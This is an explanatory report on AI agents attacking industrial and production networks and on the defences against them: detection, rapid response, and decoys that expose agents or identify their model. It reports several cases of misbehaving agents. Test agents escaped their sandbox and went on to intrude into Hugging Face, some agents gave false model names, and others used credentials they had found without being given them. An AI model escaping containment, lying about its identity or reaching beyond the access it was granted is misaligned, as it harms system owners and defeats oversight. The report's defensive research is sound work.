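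The tests ranged from mapping the network and crossing into the production zone to changing operators' screens and moving equipment. Help Net Security reports that the staff gave the models only the boundaries of the subnets (sections of the network), while InfoCom reports that the staff also gave them general directions. Both say the models had no program code or engineering documents.

The models had to stop and ask a person before exploiting a flaw or doing anything with a physical effect, and they had to point out risks to safety-critical equipment. The results are therefore evidence of what the models could do with permission, not of what they would do unsupervised.

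In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Neither account makes clear whether this includes time spent waiting for approval. If it does, a model that needed no approval would have been faster. The 16 minutes are hardly comparable with the more than six months that the attackers in Ukraine took, because those attackers had to stay hidden inside three real companies.

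The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. They saved time by combining work that usually takes several specialists days to do. They also recovered from mistakes. In the SCADA test, a model's first change had no effect on the operators' displays. The model found that it had altered the wrong version of the screen, and its next attempt took over the control-room display.

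The same model found a SCADA gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every controller it had identified. Anyone who controlled that gateway could have sent commands to the controllers while showing the operators something else. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, notes that the model only inferred this possibility and that no real operator was deceived. Even so, a gateway with that many connections needs stronger protection than any single device behind it.

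### Barriers that slowed the models

Firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers delayed some actions and blocked others. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In another run, a setting that allowed only local control prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another method or route, so most of these barriers delayed the attack but did not end it.

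A barrier that delays an agent, such as a firewall, gives defenders time to respond only if someone is alerted when the agent reaches it. The local-control setting is even better if it is a physical switch, like the key on a Tricon safety controller.

InfoCom reports that the models became harder to notice once they used the equipment's own protocols and connections that the plant already trusted. Booz Allen therefore recommends monitoring network traffic along with any changes to controllers and the industrial process. It also recommends removing default and reused passwords, which takes little effort and would have closed some of the routes the models took.

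### How far to trust the results

Booz Allen sells automatic defence, so it benefits if its customers conclude that people are too slow. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) describes the company's range of AI security products, including one meant to contain threats automatically. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but Booz Allen also chose the objectives and the equipment, and it calls the findings preliminary.

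It also did not name the models. InfoCom, citing The Register, reports that there were two, both from leading providers. The US Department of Energy, describing a testing tool called Stormbreaker, says a result depends on the model, its instructions, the tools it can use and the environment it works in. Without the names, other researchers cannot repeat the tests, and owners cannot tell whether anyone can buy the models.

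The accounts mention several runs, and a model may have needed more than one attempt to reach an objective, so "eight out of eight" is also not a success rate. An owner would want to know how often a typical run succeeds and how often security staff would have noticed it.

An earlier experiment also found a large saving in time. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used the company's Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025 to reproduce attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks, but nobody did the same work by hand for comparison. When a tool the researchers had supplied failed, the model switched to another method. Anthropic has an interest in this result too.

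The laboratory wanted the speed for testing defences. If staff can repeat an attack in an afternoon, they can change a firewall rule and check the same day whether it helps.

### The Mexican water utility

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is weaker. In May 2026, Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. One target was SADM, a water utility. The intruder got into its office network and told Claude to map it. According to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, Claude picked out a server used to manage industrial equipment, although nobody had told it to look for industrial systems.

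Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. The AI found a possible way in, but that is far short of operating equipment such as a pump. A person had chosen the target and given the orders. As in the Virginia tests, the AI invented no new method of attack, but it reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target.

The case matters most for utilities that rely on obscurity for protection. An intruder who knew nothing about water treatment might once have overlooked that server. The AI recognised it during a general search, so owners should assume that any intruder in the office network can now find the route to the plant.

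According to Help Net Security, no one has publicly attributed any of the summer's attacks on American water utilities, or the one on the British power plant, to AI.

### Predicting the water level

Even an agent that leaves few traces in the network has to change the process to do physical harm, and a monitoring program can check whether the process behaves as physics predicts. For example, the level in a tank can change only by the difference between inflow and outflow.

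Suppose the hypothetical water plant has flow meters on both pipes. Once a minute, a program uses them to predict the tank's level, and compares the prediction with the level sensor. The difference is called the residual, r:

r(k) = measured level − predicted level,

where k is the number of the reading. If the program predicts 350.0 cm and the sensor reads 351.5 cm, the residual is 1.5 cm.

Ripples and rounding mean that the residual is rarely exactly zero, so an alarm for every small difference would be useless. The program instead keeps a running score, S:

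S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − d).

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method keeps a running score, S. At each reading, it adds the size of the residual, ignoring its sign, and subtracts an allowance d for ordinary error. The score can't fall below zero, because a long quiet period could otherwise lower it so far that a later attack would be hidden. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

With d = 0.5 cm and h = 5 cm, the score develops as follows:

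| Reading | S with a steady 1.5 cm error | S with a steady 0.4 cm error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.0 (alarm) | 0 |

The larger error adds 1 cm to the score with each reading. On the fifth reading the score equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so the alarm sounds on the sixth. The smaller error is below the allowance and never causes an alarm. Lowering h to 2 cm would make the alarm sound on the third reading, but chance errors would set it off more often.

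An intruder who knows the allowance can stay below it. How far the intruder can falsify the reading depends on how the program predicts the level. If it calculates the level from the flow meters alone, a false reading can be wrong by at most 0.4 cm, which is harmless in a tank 4 metres deep. But if it starts each prediction from the previous reading, the intruder can add another 0.4 cm every minute. Each residual is still only 0.4 cm, so after an hour the reading is wrong by 24 cm with no alarm. When the program uses the flow meters alone, their small errors add up, so someone has to measure the tank by hand now and then and correct the prediction.

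Predicting the water level from flow meters also fails to reveal a wrong command. If the agent raises the set point from 4 metres to 9, more water flows in and the level rises as predicted. To catch this, the program also needs to predict when the pump should stop, in this case at 4 metres, using a copy of the approved set point that the agent cannot alter.

### Eighty-six false alarms a day

Suppose a simpler detector checks the process once a second and wrongly sounds an alarm on 0.1 percent of its checks. That sounds accurate, but a day has 86,400 seconds, so the plant would get

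86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86 false alarms a day.

If a real attack happens once a year, operators get more than 31,000 false alarms for each real attack. They would stop investigating the alarms, just as they would stop checking an AI's requests for approval if it sent too many.

Requiring several bad readings in a row reduces false alarms. If errors were independent, the chance of three in succession would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, and the plant would get a false alarm about once in 32 years. But real errors are not independent, because a sticking valve or a dirty sensor can produce hundreds of bad readings in a row. The running score will eventually trigger an alarm for these too, though the alarm will at least send someone to check equipment that needs repair.

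### What researchers learned from SWaT

Much of the research on these methods uses data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces about 19 litres of filtered water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. PLCs control each stage, and researchers can attack real pumps and valves without endangering anyone's drinking water.

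*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems* (Goh, Adepu, Junejo and colleagues, 2016) describes 11 days of recordings from 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). The plant ran normally for seven days, and the researchers carried out 36 attacks over the other four. In one attack, they raised a tank's water-level reading by a millimetre a second, so that the tank could run low while the reading went up. A detector that compares each reading only with the previous one misses this kind of gradual falsification.

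The recordings let researchers train a detector on normal operation and then test it on the attacks. Goh, Adepu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to predict the readings in the first stage, added up its prediction errors with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), and detected most of the attacks on that stage. Inoue, Yamagata, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, tested detectors on the whole plant. About 98 percent of the seconds their neural network flagged were during attacks, but it flagged only about 68 percent of all attack seconds.

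Researchers disagree about how to score such results. Scoring detectors second by second gives long attacks more weight, so a detector that catches one attack lasting hours can score well even if it misses many short ones. The plant also needs time to settle after an attack, and an alarm during that time may count as false even though the process is still abnormal.

The sharpest dispute is about point adjustment, a rule that gives a detector credit for a whole attack if it flags any one second of it. The rule rewards guessing, though it rests on the fair point that one alarm is enough to alert an operator.

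Take a "detector" that ignores the plant and sounds an alarm at random in 1 percent of all seconds. In an attack lasting 600 seconds, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99^600 ≈ 99.8%.

Suppose a test lasts 100,000 seconds and contains 20 such attacks, which take up 12,000 seconds in all. With the adjustment, nearly all 12,000 count as correctly flagged by the random alarms, and only about 880 seconds outside the attacks are falsely flagged. That makes 93 percent of the flagged seconds correct. Without the adjustment, the figure is 12 percent, which is the share of the test taken up by attacks.

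Kim, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2022) made this objection in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* and showed that random scores could rival published methods under point adjustment. The rule also gives full credit for an alarm in the last second of an attack, when the tank may already be empty. An owner choosing a detector should ask how many separate attacks it detected, how soon it raised the first alarm in each, and how many false alarms it gave per day of normal operation.

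### Why false readings call for independent sensors

All these methods fail if the intruder can falsify every reading the detector uses. An agent that controlled a gateway like the one in the Virginia laboratory could report a tank level and two flows that agree with each other while the real tank overflows. The residual would be close to zero. A better prediction would not help, because the agent could use the same formula to invent its readings.

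The detector therefore needs at least one measurement that the agent cannot change. At the water plant, this could be a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, with its own cable to a recorder that is not on the plant's network. Four metres of water exert a pressure of about 0.39 bar at the bottom. If the screen shows 3 metres and the gauge shows 0.39 bar, one of them is wrong, and someone has to go and check the tank. The electricity meter at the pump station is another check, since a running pump draws power whatever the screen shows.

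Another level sensor connected to the same controller would add much less. It would help if the first sensor broke, but an intruder in the controller could falsify both readings.

Eurasia Review applies the same argument to factories. After an intrusion, the machines may work perfectly, but the owner may be unable to prove the temperature or pressure at which they made last week's parts. Independent measurements would let the customer accept the parts, and the owner and customer could agree beforehand on which batches to set aside.

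Physical monitoring detects nothing until the process changes, no matter how many sensors are added. It would therefore have missed both the 16-minute movement through the laboratory's network and the search of SADM's office network. Only network monitoring could have given a warning that early.

### How much time the defenders have

Containment works if

detection time + decision time + isolation time < time to harm.

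All four times have to start from the same moment. Suppose the agent at the water plant raises the set point late at night, when the tank is at 4 metres. The pump adds 0.6 metres an hour and the town takes out 0.1, so the level rises by 0.5 metres an hour. If the tank overflows at 5 metres and the float switch has failed, the time to harm is two hours.

The pump should have stopped at 4 metres, after which the level would have fallen by 0.1 metres an hour. The gap between the actual and expected levels therefore grows by 0.6 metres an hour, or 1 cm a minute. The residuals in the first four minutes are 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm. With the same d and h as before, the score rises from 0.5 to 2, 4.5 and then 8, and the alarm sounds after four minutes.

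After an alert, someone has to decide what to do. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) describes a Booz Allen simulation in which a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from an alert to the incident commander's approval. The automated attacker had taken over the whole office network in six minutes. Medairy and Turner are both Booz Allen executives, and the simulation involved IT rather than a plant. But 45 minutes is not implausible, since about an hour passed at Colonial between the discovery of the ransom note and the start of the shutdown.

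The table below uses the 45 minutes and allows one minute to cut the agent's connection and undo its last command. The detection time in the second row and the surge time in the third are assumptions.

| Event | Detection | Total with human approval | Total with pre-authorised isolation | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank fills past 4 metres | 4 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 120 minutes |
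| Agent moves from the outer boundary to the control zone | 5 minutes | 51 minutes | 6 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Sudden pump stop sends a pressure surge through the pipe | 1 minute | 47 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 seconds |

For the tank, there is plenty of time to ask someone for approval. With an agent as fast as the one in the laboratory, waiting for approval would take too long, but automatic isolation would stop the agent before it reached the control zone if something detected it in its first few minutes. Reaching the control zone does no harm by itself, but it is a sensible deadline because harm can follow at once. Nothing in the table stops the pressure surge in time, so the owner needs protection in the pipe itself, such as a relief valve that opens without a computer.

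A team that responds slowly can also gain time by increasing the time to harm. A larger tank or a limit on how fast a pump can change speed works against any intruder, as does a barrier that sets off an alarm and then delays the agent.

### Isolation without waiting for approval

Pre-authorised isolation means people decide in advance what a program may disconnect and on what evidence. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* summarises Booz Allen's advice that approved actions, such as isolating a compromised system or revoking suspicious access, should run automatically within set limits.

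Medairy and Turner divide the actions by risk. A program may quarantine a file on its own, revoking a credential needs one person's confirmation, and high-risk decisions stay with people, who follow a prewritten script. In a plant, though, revoking a credential might lock an operator out of SCADA during an emergency. Cutting the link to the office network may be nearly harmless if the owner has confirmed by testing that the plant can run without it.

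The disruption caused by false alarms should determine what a program may do without human approval. If the detector gives one false alarm a week and each cuts the office link for half an hour, the office loses 26 hours of plant data a year, which most owners could accept. If each false alarm instead stopped a process that takes a day to restart, the plant would lose 52 days a year. At 86 false alarms a day, even half-hour cuts would keep the office link disconnected almost all the time.

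An owner could therefore require two independent signs before an automatic disconnection, such as an unfamiliar connection from the office and an unplanned change to a controller. This makes false alarms rarer and makes it harder for an intruder to cause an outage by deliberately triggering the alarm, but it also slows detection.

Owners have little evidence on whether automatic defence would keep up with AI attacks. In a survey for Booz Allen of more than 100 US federal officials, 36 percent thought that AI defences could, and half were unsure.

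### An automated agent that reboots equipment

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) of KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, go further than cutting connections by training a program to decide by itself when to reboot parts of a plant. The program uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to reduce a numerical penalty, and is not a language model.

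The researchers built the plant in software, with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of data packets on the network. It then does nothing, resets one of the three computers or one of the two tank processes, or resets everything at once. A reset reboots the machine and changes its credentials and network address, which removes the intruder's access.

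Because the agent cannot see the intruder directly, it keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network, such as "the intruder controls the first computer and both tanks are normal", and updates them after each set of counts. If 400 of the 500 guesses place the intruder on the first computer, the agent estimates an 80 percent probability that the intruder is there.

Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 of the 30-second periods, or about 14 days, to learn how attacks affect the traffic. They then tested three versions of the agent against three types of attacker, including one that avoided machines the agent had recently reset. The version with 500 guesses did best, and did almost as well as an agent that could see everything.

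Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender would not have. An AI attacker that changes its methods might not fit such a model well. Le and Stadler did not study whether their agent works on other networks or against other types of attack. They plan to test it on industrial equipment next.

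### What a mistaken reboot costs

The agent's willingness to reboot comes from the costs that the researchers assigned:

| State or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has corrupted a tank process | 10 per 30-second period |
| Attacker has learned to control the tanks from a computer | 3.5 per period |
| Reset of one computer | 2 |
| Reset of one tank process | 3 |
| Reset of everything | 12 |

Let p be the probability that a tank process is corrupted. Looking only one period ahead, a reset is worthwhile if

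p × 10 > 3,

so p has to exceed 30 percent. But an attack may continue. If the corruption would otherwise last ten periods, or five minutes, the condition becomes p × 100 > 3, and a reset is worthwhile at anything above 3 percent. Just above that threshold, about 97 of every 100 resets would interrupt a healthy process.

This might be acceptable for a water tank. If a mistaken reboot stops the pump for two minutes while the town is drawing the tank down by 0.4 metres an hour, the level falls by just over a centimetre. For the heat-producing reactor, a reboot that interrupts the cooling could cause the accident the agent is supposed to prevent. If that mistake carried a penalty of 300 on the same scale, a reboot would not be worthwhile even if the agent were certain of the attack, although the same evidence could justify one at the water tank.

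The penalty of 12 for resetting everything also seems too low. It is only slightly more than the penalty for having one corrupted tank for 30 seconds, and few plant managers would consider rebooting every supervisory computer and controller on the site so minor a disruption. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety requirements, which limit what a defender may do.

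Mistakes could also be frequent. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so even if only 0.1 percent were mistaken reboots, there would be about three a day. The published tests can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers compared total costs and every episode included an attacker, while a real plant may go for years without one.

A reboot can do harm even when the attack is real. It may erase evidence from a controller's memory, as apparently happened after the June shutdown at Petro Rabigh. The machine's new network address must also reach the operators' computers, or the operators can no longer monitor the process. In Le and Stadler's model, a reset always removes the intruder, but in practice an altered program in permanent storage could survive one.

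An owner could use part of this work without letting software reboot anything. Pogorelec suggests a screen showing the probability that an intruder has reached each machine, which would not require reinforcement learning. At the water plant, the program could cut the office link automatically when the probability is high, but require the supervisor's approval before acting on a controller. The supervisor knows the level in the tank and whether a crew is at the pump station, which the agent can't infer from six packet counts.

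## Decoy systems: telling an AI agent from a person or a script

Network monitoring could have given an early warning of an agent as fast as the one in the Virginia laboratory, but much of what looks odd on a network is ordinary work. A decoy is a monitored fake system, file or credential. It produces far fewer false alarms because no legitimate user has reason to touch it. Security staff call a complete fake system a honeypot.

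Researchers also use decoys to study attackers. A defender may want to know whether there is an intruder, whether it is a person or a program, and, if it is an AI agent, which model it runs on.

### What containment needs to know

If a decoy password is used in a login attempt at the hypothetical water utility, the supervisor can disable the account the attempt came from and cut the office link without knowing whether a person, an AI agent or a script (a program that follows fixed instructions) is behind it. These steps work against all three, so containment usually depends only on whether there is an intruder.

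If the intruder is an AI agent, the utility probably has less time to respond, and it has more reason to cut all the agent's connections at once. But it should not delay containment to find out whether the intruder is an AI agent.

Knowing the model's name can help the utility get the agent shut down at its source. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the utility knows which company to call, though the company still has to find the right customer account. If anyone can download the model, knowing its name may not help the utility find anyone who can stop it.

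### Why one touch means so much

Suppose the utility's staff open a real file of pump settings 1,000 times a day, and somebody uses the decoy credential by mistake once a year. An intruder also breaks in once a year, opens the file once, and uses the credential once.

| | Real file | Decoy credential |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent uses in a year | 365,000 | 1 |
| Uses by the intruder | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a given use is the intruder's | 1 in 365,001 | 1 in 2 |

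If break-ins happen only once in ten years, the chance that a decoy alert comes from a real break-in falls to 1 in 11. The utility can still investigate every alert, because there is only about one a year.

This advantage disappears if ordinary programs touch the decoy. If a backup program tries a decoy credential every week and there is one break-in a year, only 1 alert in 53 is real. Andy Smith, who runs the decoy company Tracebit, warns in ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* that internal automated systems can cause false alarms and that careless use of decoys can create new weaknesses.

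An untouched decoy is much weaker evidence than a touched one, since an intruder may never find it. Attackers can also make AI agents better at recognising decoys. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports good early results from trials by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but also a warning about a false sense of security.

### Where to put the decoy

Ghifiardi (*Optional Traps*, 2026) tested whether AI agents interact with decoys. He built a fake records service with one real flaw, a debugging page that exposed the service's key. He placed decoys nearby, including a backup file containing a fake key. In two sessions, a small AI model found the real key and exported the records in six requests. It never touched a decoy, because it already had the real key.

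Ghifiardi then put a false key where the real one had been, and compared this with simply removing the page. He ran 20 sessions of each, and 20 with the leak left open, using an even smaller model:

| Defence | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| False key on the page | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak was enough to protect the records. The decoy let the defender learn of the attack and cut the attacker off. With only 20 sessions, the true theft rate under either defence could still be as high as 16 percent.

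In a separate test on a cloud server, a login to a decoy caused the gateway to refuse the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds, even though the attacker held a valid credential. A legitimate client on the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

Ghifiardi worked alone, with one false service and models that sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. A stronger model might behave differently. Still, an owner loses little by applying the lesson about placement, fixing real leaks first and then leaving false credentials where an intruder would look for real ones.

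### The honeypot of 2024

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt to find AI agents among real attackers. The researchers put a poorly protected decoy server on the internet at ten addresses in several countries. They hid messages to AI models in its login banner, its files and the output of common commands. One message was an instruction to type a made-up command before doing anything else. If a visitor complied, the server responded with a request for the visitor's original instructions.

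A script would ignore the message, but a curious person might follow it, so Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies. Their test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Timing alone would not have been enough to identify an AI agent, because most of the ordinary bots that attacked the server were just as fast.

| Visitor | Follows the hidden message | Replies within 1.7 seconds |
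|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | Rarely |
| AI agent | Often | Usually |

In about three months the server recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and Reworr and Volkov identified eight possible AI agents. One followed the message with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds, though it did not reveal its instructions. Another also followed the message but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, so they thought it was more likely a person.

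Eight in eight million is about one in a million, and at that rate even an accurate test can mislead. If a test wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other attempts, it would produce

8,130,731 / 100,000 ≈ 81 false detections,

or about ten for every real agent. Requiring both signs helps, because few scripts follow the message and few people reply that fast.

The eight also exclude any agents that ignored the message, since those would have looked like scripts. Attackers have come to use agents much more since then. ARTEX, an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents in an attack, appeared in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

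### Asking an agent to identify itself

Hidden messages work less well on newer models. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, put one on a decoy server and had agents running five recent models attack the server. In 30 runs, no agent gave its own model's name. The researchers could analyse 21 of those runs for suspicion, and in all 21 the agent recognised the message as an attempt to manipulate it. In 12 of them, the agent then called the server a trap.

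The agents still sent 27 replies, with blank or false names. Such a reply cannot identify the model, but it suggests that the visitor is not a simple script. The drawback is that the agent may warn the person running it.

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they made identification a required step in the agent's task. Their false server offered keys an attacker would want, but opened a connection only to a client that named its model in a required field. Agents running the same five models named their model correctly in 14 of 15 runs. The server then required written records before it released the keys. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, so the researchers could compare the writing with samples from known models.

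The main experiment used 15 models, seven kinds of attack and several harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and carries out its commands.

| Evidence | Runs in which it identified the right model |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 7% |
| Writing alone | 36–54% |
| Declared name alone | 84–90% |
| Declared name, or writing if there was no valid name | 90–92% |

The lower figures for writing come from tests on types of attack or harness that the samples did not include. Even the combined method was wrong in about one run in ten, so a defender relying on it would sometimes call the wrong company.

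In about a third of the runs, the agent gave at least one false name without being instructed to. An agent running Grok 4.6 made 123 connection requests under 69 different names, and gave its true name once. Pasquini and colleagues dealt with this by listing common false names, many of them the names of retired models, and accepting the first valid name that was not on the list.

An attacker can defeat the question by telling the agent to lie. When the researchers tried this with six models, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95 percent to 8 percent. The writing still identified the right model in 77 percent of runs, compared with 81 percent without the instruction. (These figures are higher than those in the table partly because the test used fewer models and only one kind of attack.)

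The researchers suggest accepting a claimed name only if they have writing samples from that model, and otherwise judging by the writing. This raised accuracy in the lying test from 8 to 79 percent. But all three false names in the test belonged to models without samples. An attacker who chose the name of a model with samples would get past the rule.

They also identified the harness, choosing correctly among four candidates in 92 percent of runs. One method was to leave a request unanswered and measure how long the harness waited before giving up. The wait depends mostly on the software, so telling the model to lie about its name would not change it.

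Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so the 90 percent figure measures how often the method picks the right model when the defender already knows the attacker is an agent. It does not measure how well the method distinguishes agents from people or scripts.

### Timing, style and supervised agents

Many intruders do not fit neatly into one category. The person who attacked the Mexican water utility, for example, gave orders to Claude. If such a person approves every command, the replies come at human speed even though a model wrote them. A person may also copy text from a chatbot that has no connection to the network. The writing then suggests a model, but stopping that model would not remove the intruder's access.

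| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fast replies | A person typing | Scripts are fast too |
| Slow replies | Very little | A supervised agent is slow |
| A sensible answer to hidden text | A simple script | A person can answer, and an agent can ignore it |
| Writing and command style | Some models | The model may be new, or a person may have copied its text |

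The writing test misidentifies unfamiliar models, because it picks the nearest one it has samples for. Adding a model takes only a few new samples, but somebody has to collect them after each release. A declared name, by contrast, can identify a model nobody has sampled. In a small trial on the internet, traps set by Pasquini and colleagues recorded an agent that gave its model as DeepSeek V4.1, which was not among their 15 models. An attacker could also switch models halfway through, and the defender might then mistake one intruder for two.

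On a website, a defender can observe a visitor's behavior as well as text. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the students and from one another. Some, for example, pasted whole answers or jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the screen. A program trained on these patterns detected all seven agents, while a commercial service from Cloudflare detected one.

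None of these agents tried to pass as a person, and an intruder typing commands into a server leaves no mouse movements. The method may be more useful for finding authorised agents. An employee who lets an AI agent use her browser gives it her own login, so the owner's records show only her name.

### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

Decoys depend on legitimate users leaving them alone, which AI agents may not do. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but looked at the debugging page anyway, chose the false key it found there, and lost its access.

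The agent at PocketOS behaved similarly when it searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file. If that token had been a decoy, using it would have triggered an alert and deleted nothing. When an authorised agent uses a decoy, there may be no intruder, but the owner still learns that the agent looks for access nobody gave it.

The water utility's response should depend on which account used the decoy. If the account belongs to the AI that plans the pumping, the gateway can suspend the AI and let the PLC take over, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false. If it belongs to an employee, security staff should call her, because an intruder may have her password or she may have a browsing agent running. Ghifiardi recommends measures that are easy to reverse, and his gateway blocked a client for only 15 minutes at a time. That is long enough for a phone call, but the block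 should continue if nobody has found an explanation by then.

### Diverting an agent into a copy

A defender can move an intruder somewhere harmless instead of cutting it off. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) made isolated copies of a set of vulnerable web applications, each copy with its own storage and a false secret. Before the attack, an AI model read each application's code, predicted where an attacker would try to get in, and planned decoys. This typically cost a little over two dollars per application.

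During the attack, a router monitored each client. If a client used a decoy or attacked one of the predicted weak points, the router sent all its requests to the copy from then on. The table shows how many of the real applications the agents compromised.

| Attacker | Applications | No defence | With diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
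| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs against the first set with diversion were valid, so the zero there is less certain than it looks. ARTEX's attacks still succeeded against 14 of the 40 copies and 12 of the 20 new ones. In 10 of the valid runs with this defence, ARTEX also reported a planted false secret as genuine, which would have given the person running it false information.

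The danger is that some requests reach the real application before the router acts. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in 20 to 27 seconds. In one run it needed more than 31,000 requests, and the application was safe only because they all went to a page that did not exist.

Roh and colleagues checked for false alarms with a harmless program that followed links. In 117 runs, across this defence and a more elaborate version, the router never diverted the program but twice marked it as suspicious. The program did not log in, search or upload anything, so real users could cause more false alarms. The router could easily tell clients apart because the attacker had its own connection, but an agent that changed its address might look like a new visitor and reach the real application again.

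The experiment did not test simply blocking the same clients, and each agent attacked each application only once per defence. The missing comparison is important because in Ghifiardi's tests the ordinary fix protected the records without a decoy. Diversion may still be worthwhile for the evidence it yields, because staff can watch an intruder in an isolated copy with less risk that it reaches other systems.

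A plant should not divert its own users in this way. If the router misclassified an operator as an intruder, the operator would adjust a decoy pump while the real tank ran dry. The router in the experiment never returned a diverted client to the real system.

### Decoys in a plant

In September 2025 a pro-Russian group called TwoNet broke into what it thought was a Dutch water facility and boasted about it. The Record reports that the facility was a decoy built by the security company Forescout. According to Forescout, the group got in through the operators' interface. Dale Peterson (2025), who writes about industrial security, says it changed controllers' set points, cut off their readings and disabled logs and alarms. He calls the decoy "a very soft target" because it was apparently open to the internet with default passwords. The decoy recorded what the intruder did but not who it was,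 and Peterson notes that the link to TwoNet rests on the group's own claims in a chat.

If that interface had been connected to a real pump, the intruder could have operated the pump. An OT decoy must never be able to command real equipment, because the owner expects intruders to take the decoy over, and an AI agent that does so may look for a way out. At the water plant, the decoy controller should have no link to a real controller, whether by cable, radio or a shared server, and its passwords should not work anywhere else. Its alerts can leave through a one-way gateway. Staff should check that they cannot reach the real pump from the decoy before they put the decoy into service, and again after every change to the network.

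The decoy's false readings also need to stay off the operators' real screen. If an empty tank appears there, somebody may start the pump and flood the street. Security staff should receive the decoy's alerts separately from the water-level alarms, and the operators should know that the decoy exists.

An intruder may also use the decoy from an operator's own workstation. A program can still cut the office link automatically, but the supervisor should decide whether to block the workstation.

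## Hugging Face, July 2026: finding and removing AI agents from a production network

Most alerts are less clear than one from a decoy. In July 2026, security staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to distinguish the activity of AI agents from ordinary activity on its production network, the computers that run its public service. The agents had been in the network for about two and a half days when the staff cut them off.

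OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Without being told to, the agents escaped the isolated test environment and went looking for the answers, which they guessed might be on Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew none of this when it contained the intrusion, a week before OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests.

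Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. The agents uploaded a dataset that used a flaw in the processing software to make one of these servers, called a worker, return private files, including credentials. A second flaw in that software let them run their own programs on the worker. They then collected more credentials and moved into the company's server clusters, which are groups of servers that software manages as one.

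The timeline's summary, which appears in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters of related actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, nearly 108 hours later. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

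| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment, building a command channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, securing a way back, cleaning up |

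Saturday's count works out at one action every 11 seconds for 24 hours. A person could type that fast for a few minutes.

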